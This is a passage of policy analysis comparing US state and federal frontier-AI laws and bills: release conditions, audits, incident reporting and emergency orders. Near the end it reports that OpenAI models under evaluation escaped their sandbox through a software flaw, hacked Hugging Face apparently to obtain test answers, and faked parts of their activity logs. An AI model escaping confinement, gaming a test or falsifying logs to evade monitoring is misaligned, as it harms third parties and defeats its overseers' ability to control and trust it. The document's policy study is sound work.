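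Releasing this model without safeguards would almost certainly have breached SB 1047. The company could not argue that the model merely repeated public information, because the students in the comparison group also had internet access. Even if a court hesitated to call the overall risk unreasonable, the company would have ignored a danger it found in its own test, which would suggest that it had not taken reasonable care. New York's Attorney General would have had a similar case, though the company could have replied that a biological attack was not a "probable" consequence of the release. Under S. 2938, the company could join the programme, give the department what it asked for and sell the model, even if the government called the model dangerous in its report.

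The company now trains the model to refuse such requests and adds a filter to block dangerous answers. In a second trial of the same size, 7 of 50 students with the model produce workable plans, compared with 6 of 50 without it. Both state bills would let the company decide whether this is good enough.

The measured difference of 2 percentage points is weaker evidence for the safeguards than it looks, because with groups of 50 the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 11 points below zero to 15 points above. The trial therefore cannot rule out that most of the original 18-point effect survived the safeguards. Narrowing the margin of error to 5 points either way would take about 350 students per group, and recruiting them could add weeks or months. Outside testers could also try to get round the filter, which would give the company another kind of evidence, perhaps sooner. The release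 would be hard to defend if they succeeded in an afternoon.

The safeguards would help much less if the company published the weights, since other people could train away the refusals and run the model without the filter. SB 1047 required the testing procedure to address such changes, and New York's protocol also had to account for modified models. A company could therefore have been allowed to sell access to a model but not to publish its weights.

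| | SB 1047, final text | RAISE Act, June 2025 | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The developer, then a court if the Attorney General sues | The developer, then a court if the Attorney General sues | The developer, provided it takes part in the programme |
| By what standard? | Reasonable care, and no unreasonable risk | Appropriate safeguards, and no unreasonable risk | Participation and supply of requested materials |
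| On what evidence? | The developer's own tests, with a yearly audit | The developer's own tests | Government tests, whose results do not bind the developer |
| How long could it take? | As long as the developer's tests and safeguards take | As long as the developer's tests and safeguards take | As long as supplying the materials takes, or indefinitely if officials insist on finishing the tests |
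| What if it misjudges the risk? | Fines if there is harm or imminent danger; damages; possible injunction | Fines of up to $10 million, then $30 million; possible injunction | No penalty under the bill |

Foley & Lardner expected SB 1047's oversight to substantially affect how quickly models reached the market. The firm gave no estimate, and it was describing the July version, which still included a new state regulator. Under the final text, a company that already ran trials like these would have lost time mainly to extra tests its lawyers required before approving the release.

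### Is "unreasonable risk" too vague to plan by?

The company's lawyers would have had trouble deciding whether the second trial was enough or the law required the larger one, because neither state bill said. The AI Alliance, which campaigned against the RAISE Act, called the standard subjective and argued that open-source developers cannot foresee every misuse of a model they give away. An article in Lawfare raised the related problem of defining a clear standard of care while the technology changes so quickly. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the Attorney General would have extraordinary discretion to decide what "unreasonable risk" meant. That is an overstatement, because the Attorney General could only sue and would have had to persuade a judge. Still, the threat of a lawsuit just before a launch might make a cautious company wait.

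Supporters replied that courts use these standards routinely. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* called both "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk" extremely common in law, and noted that developers could already be liable for negligence. In August the Legislature had replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* said this probably made the safety standard less rigorous but the law more certain, since "reasonable care" has centuries of precedent.

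SB 1047 also listed factors for courts to consider: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The comparison with other companies would have been the most useful for planning, because a developer could look at what its rivals published and try to do at least as well. That comparison would have offered the public little protection if the whole industry was careless, though the bill said that none of the factors was conclusive. The RAISE Act had no such list.

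American courts sometimes explain negligence with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P is the probability of the loss that the precaution would remove. Suppose a biological attack would do $100 billion of harm, counting the lives lost. A $20 million filter is worth installing if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than 1 in 5,000. Leaving the filter out would be hard to justify for a model that had more than doubled the number of workable plans. Holding the model back for several months might cost $1 billion, which is worthwhile only if the delay lowers the chance by more than 1 in 100. Nobody has the data to say whether the reduction from a delay would be closer to 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

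So the critics have a better case against the ban than against the duty to install safeguards. Courts in negligence cases also usually know how an accident happened and can often look at earlier ones, but a court asked to stop a release would have to estimate how likely a kind of disaster was that had never occurred.

AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* asked why a model that had passed an independent audit should also have to meet a reasonableness standard. The RAISE Act as passed did not require an audit, but SB 1047 included both requirements. One reason to keep both is that a yearly audit may predate the newest model.

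Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that under a pure disclosure law, with no reasonableness standard, a company could announce that it did essentially nothing about catastrophic risk because it thought the risk unimportant. The original RAISE Act would have let the state challenge that company in court. The Institute for Law & AI published a proposal to go further and make developers strictly liable for harm arising from the inherently dangerous nature of their models, however careful they had been. Courts could then award damages without deciding what was reasonable, but strict liability would not determine whether a developer could release a model.

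Americans for Responsible Innovation also wanted federal agencies to be able to set formal standards, which would give developers something more definite to follow. SB 1047 would have moved toward this by requiring a state agency to issue guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, due by January 2027 according to Inside Global Tech. Developers could have faced fines for violations from January 2026, a year before the guidance was due.

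## Which federal proposals of 2026 would let the government stop a model?

Most of the federal frontier bills of 2026 would let the government stop a model, but they differ on when. The MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act would have officials or licensed assessors examine every advanced model before release. The FRONTIER Act would leave ordinary releases to the developer and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model only if it posed an imminent danger. Congress has passed none of them.

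### Ordinary releases under the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other House members. The bill defines a frontier developer as any company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Large and very large developers, which meet the revenue and spending thresholds described earlier, have further duties.

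| Developer | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the day of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; register with the Commerce Department; normally send it a summary of risks from internal use every three months |
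| Very large | Retain a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment |

Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer must publish the release report "before, or concurrently with" the model's release. The report covers the model's intended uses, its restrictions, the developer's risk assessments and their results, and any part outsiders played in those assessments. No official has to read the report or approve the model before release. The report covers only risk assessments made under the developer's safety framework, and only large developers need a framework, so a smaller company could truthfully list no assessments and still comply.

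One of the bill's duties can apply before training. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement lists the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, and needs no approval. The penalty for not having a current statement is $10,000 a day, about 0.2 per cent of the daily chip rent in the example run. A newcomer would not need a statement before its first large run, because a company becomes a frontier developer only by starting such a run.

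For the yearly compliance audit, neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result.

Very large developers would also need a verification organisation, which would report at least every six months on whether the company had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as precautions adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. In symbols, a model passes if:

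V > P × L

V is the expected value of the benefits, P is the probability of a catastrophe with the precautions in place, and L is the loss the catastrophe would cause.

This test is easier to satisfy than the negligence formula described earlier. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion of benefits and had a 10 per cent chance of causing a $100 billion attack. The expected loss is $10 billion, less than the benefits, so the model passes. It would pass even if the developer left out a $20 million filter that would halve the chance of an attack and so prevent $5 billion of expected losses. The negligence formula would require the filter, because it compares the cost of each extra precaution with the harm that precaution prevents. The Commerce Department could partly correct this through the minimum requirements it must set for assessments.

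The bill does not directly require developers to meet the benchmark, so failing the test would not in itself break the law. The developer would have 14 days to say what it would do about the organisation's recommendations, and the organisation would have another seven to judge whether that was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer would have to send the department a summary that included this opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report. The bill penalises developers that skip these steps or misrepresent the facts. The department must also set out in regulations when corrective action is mandatory, which might in effect require developers to meet the benchmark.

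The organisation would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of concluding that one existed, however long its investigation had taken.

### How an emergency order would work

The Secretary could act without a referral and against a frontier developer of any size. An emergency order could suspend or restrict a model's release, internal use or development, which presumably includes training runs. A narrower order could, for example, cut off certain customers.

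The legal test is whether the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is "present or impending". This definition is ambiguous. A catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of disaster, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon arguably presents one now, even if nobody is planning an attack. A developer would reply that "imminent" means the attack must be close. The broader reading would make the power to stop a model much more useful before a release.

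The Secretary can begin by issuing a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem, or explain in writing why the danger is too imminent to wait. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days.

The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. The Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. A developer might still doubt that the hearing was impartial, because the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chooses would run it.

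To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. The order must be supported by a written finding that gives its factual basis. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the order also requires a technical assessment that applies them. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding each time. The two orders together could stop a model for 135 days.

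The deadlines could also help the developer. If the Secretary had not ruled on a hearing request by day 45, the provisional order would lapse and no final order could follow. The Secretary could issue another provisional order only on materially different facts.

Every order must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once those conditions are met or the danger has passed. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it, so a company might lose 45 days of sales before a judge looked at the case. The federal district court in Washington could then set aside a final order that was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Judges applying that standard usually defer to an agency's reasonable view of technical evidence. The suspension would continue during the lawsuit unless the court decided otherwise.

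Breaking an order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years. The order would normally cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid it by fine-tuning and renaming the model. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them, so it would do little about weights that strangers had already downloaded.

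The bill would also limit the government. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* describes emergency orders as the only way any federal actor may restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Recent events probably help explain this clause. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Obernolte and three colleagues asked the department for its legal authority and technical evaluations, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). The Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) shows that senators asked the administration in August what standards it used to restrict models. The clause might not have prevented the June controls, because officials could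 have given another reason for them, such as keeping technology from a rival country.

### The other proposals

The emergency power was a late addition. Obernolte and Trahan's June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, included frameworks, release reports and verification organisations, but the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Trahan's office lists no emergency order. The draft's framework and verification duties applied to every developer with more than $500 million in revenue. The July bill requires frameworks from some companies with less revenue, but requires verification only from the largest. It also cuts the deadline for reporting most incidents from 15 days to 72 hours and omits the draft's whistleblower protection.

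| Proposal | How could the government stop a model? | Published text | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | No emergency order | Discussion draft | Source of the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Emergency order | Yes | Introduced in the House |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Power to block dangerous models | Yes | No Republican sponsor in early December |
| SAFE AI Act | Block on release, or emergency order | Discussion draft | Not yet introduced |
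| MONITOR Act | Refusal of approval | Yes | Introduced in the Senate |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown order in an emergency | Yes | Introduced in the House |
| Senate negotiators' bill | Block on release | None by mid-September | Terms under discussion in September |
| Senator Cantwell's principles | Federal testing, with no bill to define any power to block | Principles only | Published in October |

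Trahan announced revisions to the FRONTIER Act on 19 November. The revised bill still relies on verification organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. Obernolte had not joined the bill by early December, although he and Trahan were still talking.

The SAFE AI Act goes further. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and a draft text on 2 December, Targeted News Service reported. Its government evaluators would hold models to official safety standards. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also limit how quickly a company's models improve or the inputs used to develop them, and could require a set level of human oversight. They say CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Such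 a rule could slow a company long before it had a model to release. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, with its approval requirement for every release, on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, addresses whether a company is able to stop its model at all. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’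 under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act does not explicitly require developers to keep this ability, so the two bills would complement each other. Congress would still have to decide which department was in charge, because the FRONTIER Act makes the Commerce Secretary's orders the only lawful way for the government to stop a model.

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that a Senate bill might arrive the following week. Four days later, Stan wrote that no text was public and that the negotiators were still arguing about who should run the safety tests. Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks. Their bill would impose a duty of care and let the government block a model, but a block could be challenged in federal court.

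Bills that have not become law lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats take control of Congress that month. Cantwell, now the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, would be the natural choice to replace Cruz as chair, so the October principles may matter more than their lack of legal text suggests. Any bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

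### Standing review or emergency power?

A standing review can delay every covered model because it examines each one before release, while an emergency power delays only the models the government uses it against. If developers released 100 covered models a year, a review that added 30 days to each would cause 3,000 days of delay, while suspending two of them for the full 135 days would cause 270. The difference would be smaller if reviewers worked alongside the developer's own testers.

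The emergency power is less effective at stopping a model in time. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could finish a model just after its verification organisation's six-monthly report and release it on 1 April. The organisation has continuing access and might notice a problem earlier, but if it reached its conclusion on 20 April and referred the matter on 23 April, the Secretary could issue an order that day. A company that sells access could then switch the model off after about three weeks of use, but the order would come too late if the company had published the weights.

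The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment of a very large developer when the risk had changed significantly, but the developer would not have to delay the release until the assessment was finished. A short notice period would help more, because if developers had to file the release report two weeks in advance, the Secretary could stop a dangerous model before its weights were public. The requirement would delay other releases by two weeks at most, and often not at all, because a company could file while it prepared the launch.

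A standing review also has gaps. Reviewers may miss a danger that appears only when users combine the model with new tools, so even an approved model might later need an emergency order. A review at release also comes too late if the developer loses control of the model during internal use. Representative Erin Houchin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment the same week the bill was introduced, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Orders under the FRONTIER Act could apply to a model during internal use, and the SAFE AI Act would have the model tested before internal use began. Of the bills described here, the SAFE AI draft most clearly combines a standing review with an emergency power.

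Third Way's *Check before launch* argues that CAISI should screen models before release, partly because everyone understands how a government regulator works. That would be clearer than current practice. The Center for American Progress argues that the government already approves releases informally, citing OpenAI's decision to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Hashim and colleagues similarly see the MONITOR Act as formalising the administration's approach. A statute with published standards could make delays more predictable than they are under such an informal system, even if no shorter.

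### What critics say

Safety advocates think the FRONTIER Act would give the government a lot of information but rarely let it stop a model. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident require no actual harm. A developer would have to report stolen weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, but the government could suspend a model only over much greater harm. The supporters' best reply is that a report could supply the evidence for an emergency order, and that a high threshold keeps officials from interfering with ordinary products. The advocates are still right about medium-sized harms, because a model that did $200 million of damage in each of ten separate cyberattacks might never meet a definition that requires more than $1 billion in a single incident.

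The June draft had faced stronger criticism. One safety group said the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). McGuireWoods quoted a House Democratic commission on AI as saying it "does not meet the enormity" of the task. The Institute for Law & AI preferred to improve the draft rather than drop it, and the July bill's emergency orders gave that view some support. Suhas Subramanyam, another sponsor, called the July bill imperfect but said Congress needed something that could pass.

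The June draft also met opposition from some in industry, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. Anthropic instead circulated its own bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). It would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. These limits would protect companies from arbitrary or political decisions, a reasonable concern after the June export controls. But as the April example illustrates, the weights may already be public by the time a risk is plainly imminent.

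Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator would still have a reason to please the developer, who could hire someone else next time. To counter this, the FRONTIER Act would have the government license verification organisations. The department would have to revoke an organisation's licence if the models it verified proved inadequately protected, unless the organisation had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But the bill would also weaken the organisations' incentive to be rigorous by making them immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

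### Overriding state laws

The most bitter dispute is over preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. Supporters of the July bill wanted one national standard instead of different rules in different states. Members of both parties objected. Republican Representative Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

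The June draft would have overridden any state law aimed specifically at the development of AI models, but only for three years. The July bill would override state laws on catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting, with no expiry date. A state could apparently still pass a rule like SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, because the developer would judge its own compliance. A state could not require an outside auditor's certificate before release.

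The July bill also leaves unclear whether it would override existing state laws. It stops states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", which might spare laws already in force, but the sponsors' summary names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. A developer in California could have spent months unsure whether SB 53 still applied.

By December the politics had shifted, and Hashim and colleagues found that the revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI draft and the MONITOR Act would all leave stronger state laws in place. Jacobs called the SAFE AI proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, a Utah Republican, also welcomed the freedom it left states to set their own safeguards. The argument against a patchwork of state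 laws is weak while those laws mostly require similar disclosures, since a company can largely reuse the same documents. It would become much stronger if several states began testing models themselves, because a developer might then have to wait for the slowest state before a national launch.

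## What do the state laws already passed require instead?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law, and all three rely mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new model by its release. None sets a limit on how dangerous a released model may be. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's and most of Illinois's take effect a year later, so only California's has any record in practice.

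### California's SB 53

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on ten subjects, according to AGORA's archived copy of the text. The subjects include how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it reviews all this before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The developer decides what to say about each subject. For example, it must describe how it "approaches" using outside assessors, but could apparently write that it seldom uses them.

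In the report due at release, every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, the part outsiders played, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document that leading developers already publish with a new model.

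On the day of release, then, a large developer must have:

- a published framework;
- a published report with both parts;
- completed whatever its own framework promises to do before a release.

To release a model, a larger frontier developer does not need an outside test, an auditor's opinion, a means of shutting the model down or a finding that the risk is acceptable. It does not have to notify the state before the release, and no official has to read the report. A company that truthfully disclosed an alarming test result could lawfully release the model the same day, unless its framework ruled that out. A smaller frontier developer needs only the basic report, which does not have to mention risk.

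SB 53 sets no separate conditions for starting a training run, but a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins its first run above the threshold. A company that already has more than $500 million in revenue would therefore need a framework from the first day of that run, and in practice would have to write it beforehand.

After release, the main duty is to report critical safety incidents. The law recognises four kinds:

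- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last can occur before any harm is done, and it does not count if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

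Companies send the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. The law does not give the office power to stop the internal use. Outsiders will therefore rarely be able to tell whether a company is following its framework before release, which makes the law's whistleblower protections important. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents can report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, and their employer may not retaliate.

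A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement, does not report an incident or breaks its own framework, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The penalty clause does not mention smaller developers, so one that published no report would break the law without facing this fine.

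### New York's amended RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to change it. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

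The amendments to New York's RAISE Act repealed the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, along with the duty to put appropriate safeguards in place before release. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Older summaries can be misleading. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) still describes the release ban, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a yearly independent audit. Neither the version passed in June 2025 nor the amended Act requires an audit, so that item seems to come from an earlier print of the bill.

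Much of New York's new text copies California's. The required frameworks and release reports are nearly the same (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls them identical), but New York's wording is more demanding. California's law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the text before the New York State Senate requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York would therefore have a better case against a company that published only generalities.

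New York kept the original Act's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. But New York also adopted California's narrow definition of an incident, so the shorter deadline will apply to few events.

The largest addition is a new office within the Department of Financial Services that can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the office will receive safety reports that would have gone to the Attorney General under the original Act. The Attorney General will still bring the lawsuits. Large developers will pay for the office. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without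 filing a disclosure statement like the FRONTIER Act's, and they must renew it at least every two years. This filing is the only New York requirement that can apply before training, and the statement contains nothing about safety.

Hochul's complaint about specificity was partly justified, because the original Act never explained what made a risk unreasonable. But the amendments removed the standard instead of clarifying it. They could have listed factors for courts to consider, as SB 1047 did, or required the new office to define the standard. Assembly member Alex Bores, who wrote the original bill, favours acting before harm occurs, as the release ban would have done. Criticising Newsom's veto of SB 1047, he told Mission Local that national security depends on planning for an attack in advance. Most of the provisions that replaced the ban let the state learn of a danger but give it no way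 to intervene.

### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the date as 7 July. Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later (Wilson Sonsini). Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger (Illinois Senate GOP, 2026, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*). The maximum penalties match New York's.

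The Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a large developer to hire a technically competent auditor each year. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state.

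The audit would be a real check on whether a company keeps its promises, which outsiders can now judge only from what the company publishes or what an employee reveals. The auditor would not judge whether the promises were adequate, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. As with SB 1047's yearly audit, release would not depend on the audit.

Before release, Illinois requires essentially what California does, a report published by the time the model comes out. The Senate's version adds that the risk summaries must be machine-readable and that large developers must file a disclosure statement like New York's from 2027. Under that version, a large developer would have to summarise the assessments made under its framework during 2027, although Illinois would not yet require it to have a framework. This should matter little, because any company of that size operating in California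 already needs one there.

### The laws and bills compared

| Law or bill | Duty before training | Condition on release | Outside audit | Incident deadline | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Security, shutdown capability, safety protocol | Tests and safeguards; no unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yearly | 72 hours | 30 per cent of training compute cost, plus damages |
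| RAISE Act, June 2025 (replaced) | None for established developers; an early print required newcomers to have a protocol | Protocol and safeguards; no unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | 72 hours | $30 million |
| SB 53 (in force) | None specific to training | Published report; any condition in the developer's own framework | None | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | $1 million per violation |
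| RAISE Act, amended (from 2027) | Disclosure statement | As in SB 53 | None | 72 hours; 24 if life is in danger | $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027 and 2028) | Disclosure statement | As in SB 53, with the framework from 2028 | Yearly, on compliance | 72 hours; 24 if life is in danger | $3 million per later violation |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 (not passed) | Disclosure statement | Published report; an emergency order can suspend the model | Yearly, on compliance; very large developers also need a verification organisation | 72 hours | $10 million a day, and prison for wilful violators, for breaking an emergency order |

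### Can a published framework hold back a release?

California's SB 53 makes the promises a developer makes in its safety framework binding, so the state's Attorney General could sue over a broken promise that would previously have led only to bad publicity.

The fines are so small that they add little deterrence. Suppose a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue expects a new model to raise its sales by 10 per cent, or about $1.4 million a day. Delaying the release by 30 days to add a missing safeguard would cost it about $41 million in sales. A single $1 million fine would cost less than one day of delay, so the company would make more money by releasing the model and paying the fine, even if it were certain to lose in court.

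The result depends on how a court counts violations, which the law does not explain. If each day on the market counted as a separate violation, fines for 30 days could reach $30 million in California, still less than the lost sales. In New York, where later violations carry a higher penalty, fines could reach $88 million, and waiting would be cheaper.

SB 53's penalty clause also does not mention injunctions, which the Attorney General could have sought under SB 1047. California's general law against unfair business practices might allow one, but nobody knows how a court would apply that law to a model release. A company would have other reasons to keep its commitments, since a proven breach could damage its reputation and help anyone who later sued it for negligence.

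SB 53 also allows a developer to modify its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It is unclear whether a company may rely on a weaker rule before publishing it. Either way, a company that saw a problem coming could relax the rule and wait for the criticism to pass. This is a realistic risk. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger thresholds.

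### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had broken its framework came in February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. Its framework called for special safeguards at that level, to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released the model without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

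OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. It also said GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such autonomy, although the company had no definitive way to measure this and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

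SB 53 excuses a misleading statement made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for breaking a framework. In court, OpenAI would therefore have to show that its reading of the framework was correct, and a clarification issued on release day would be weak evidence of what the framework had meant before. The Attorney General's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation. The model was already on sale during the dispute.

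### The Hugging Face incident

A more serious incident tested SB 53's reporting requirement in the summer. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters off, in an environment meant to have no access to the open internet. The models found an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the test's answers. At a hearing on 10 August, an official of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

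KQED explained that nobody had died or been injured and that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The second reason is open to doubt, because the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking. Mission Local also reported that the models had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like an attempt to subvert monitoring. Whether this showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk is harder to judge, but the state could reasonably have concluded that it did, since models that OpenAI had tried to confine had attacked another company.

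State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right about reporting, because the bill required a report when a model acted autonomously, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Its earlier duties to secure the model and be able to shut it down would have applied, but its conditions on release and internal use would not have, because they exempted reasonable evaluation.

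California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). No penalty or lawsuit under SB 53 appears to be public. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

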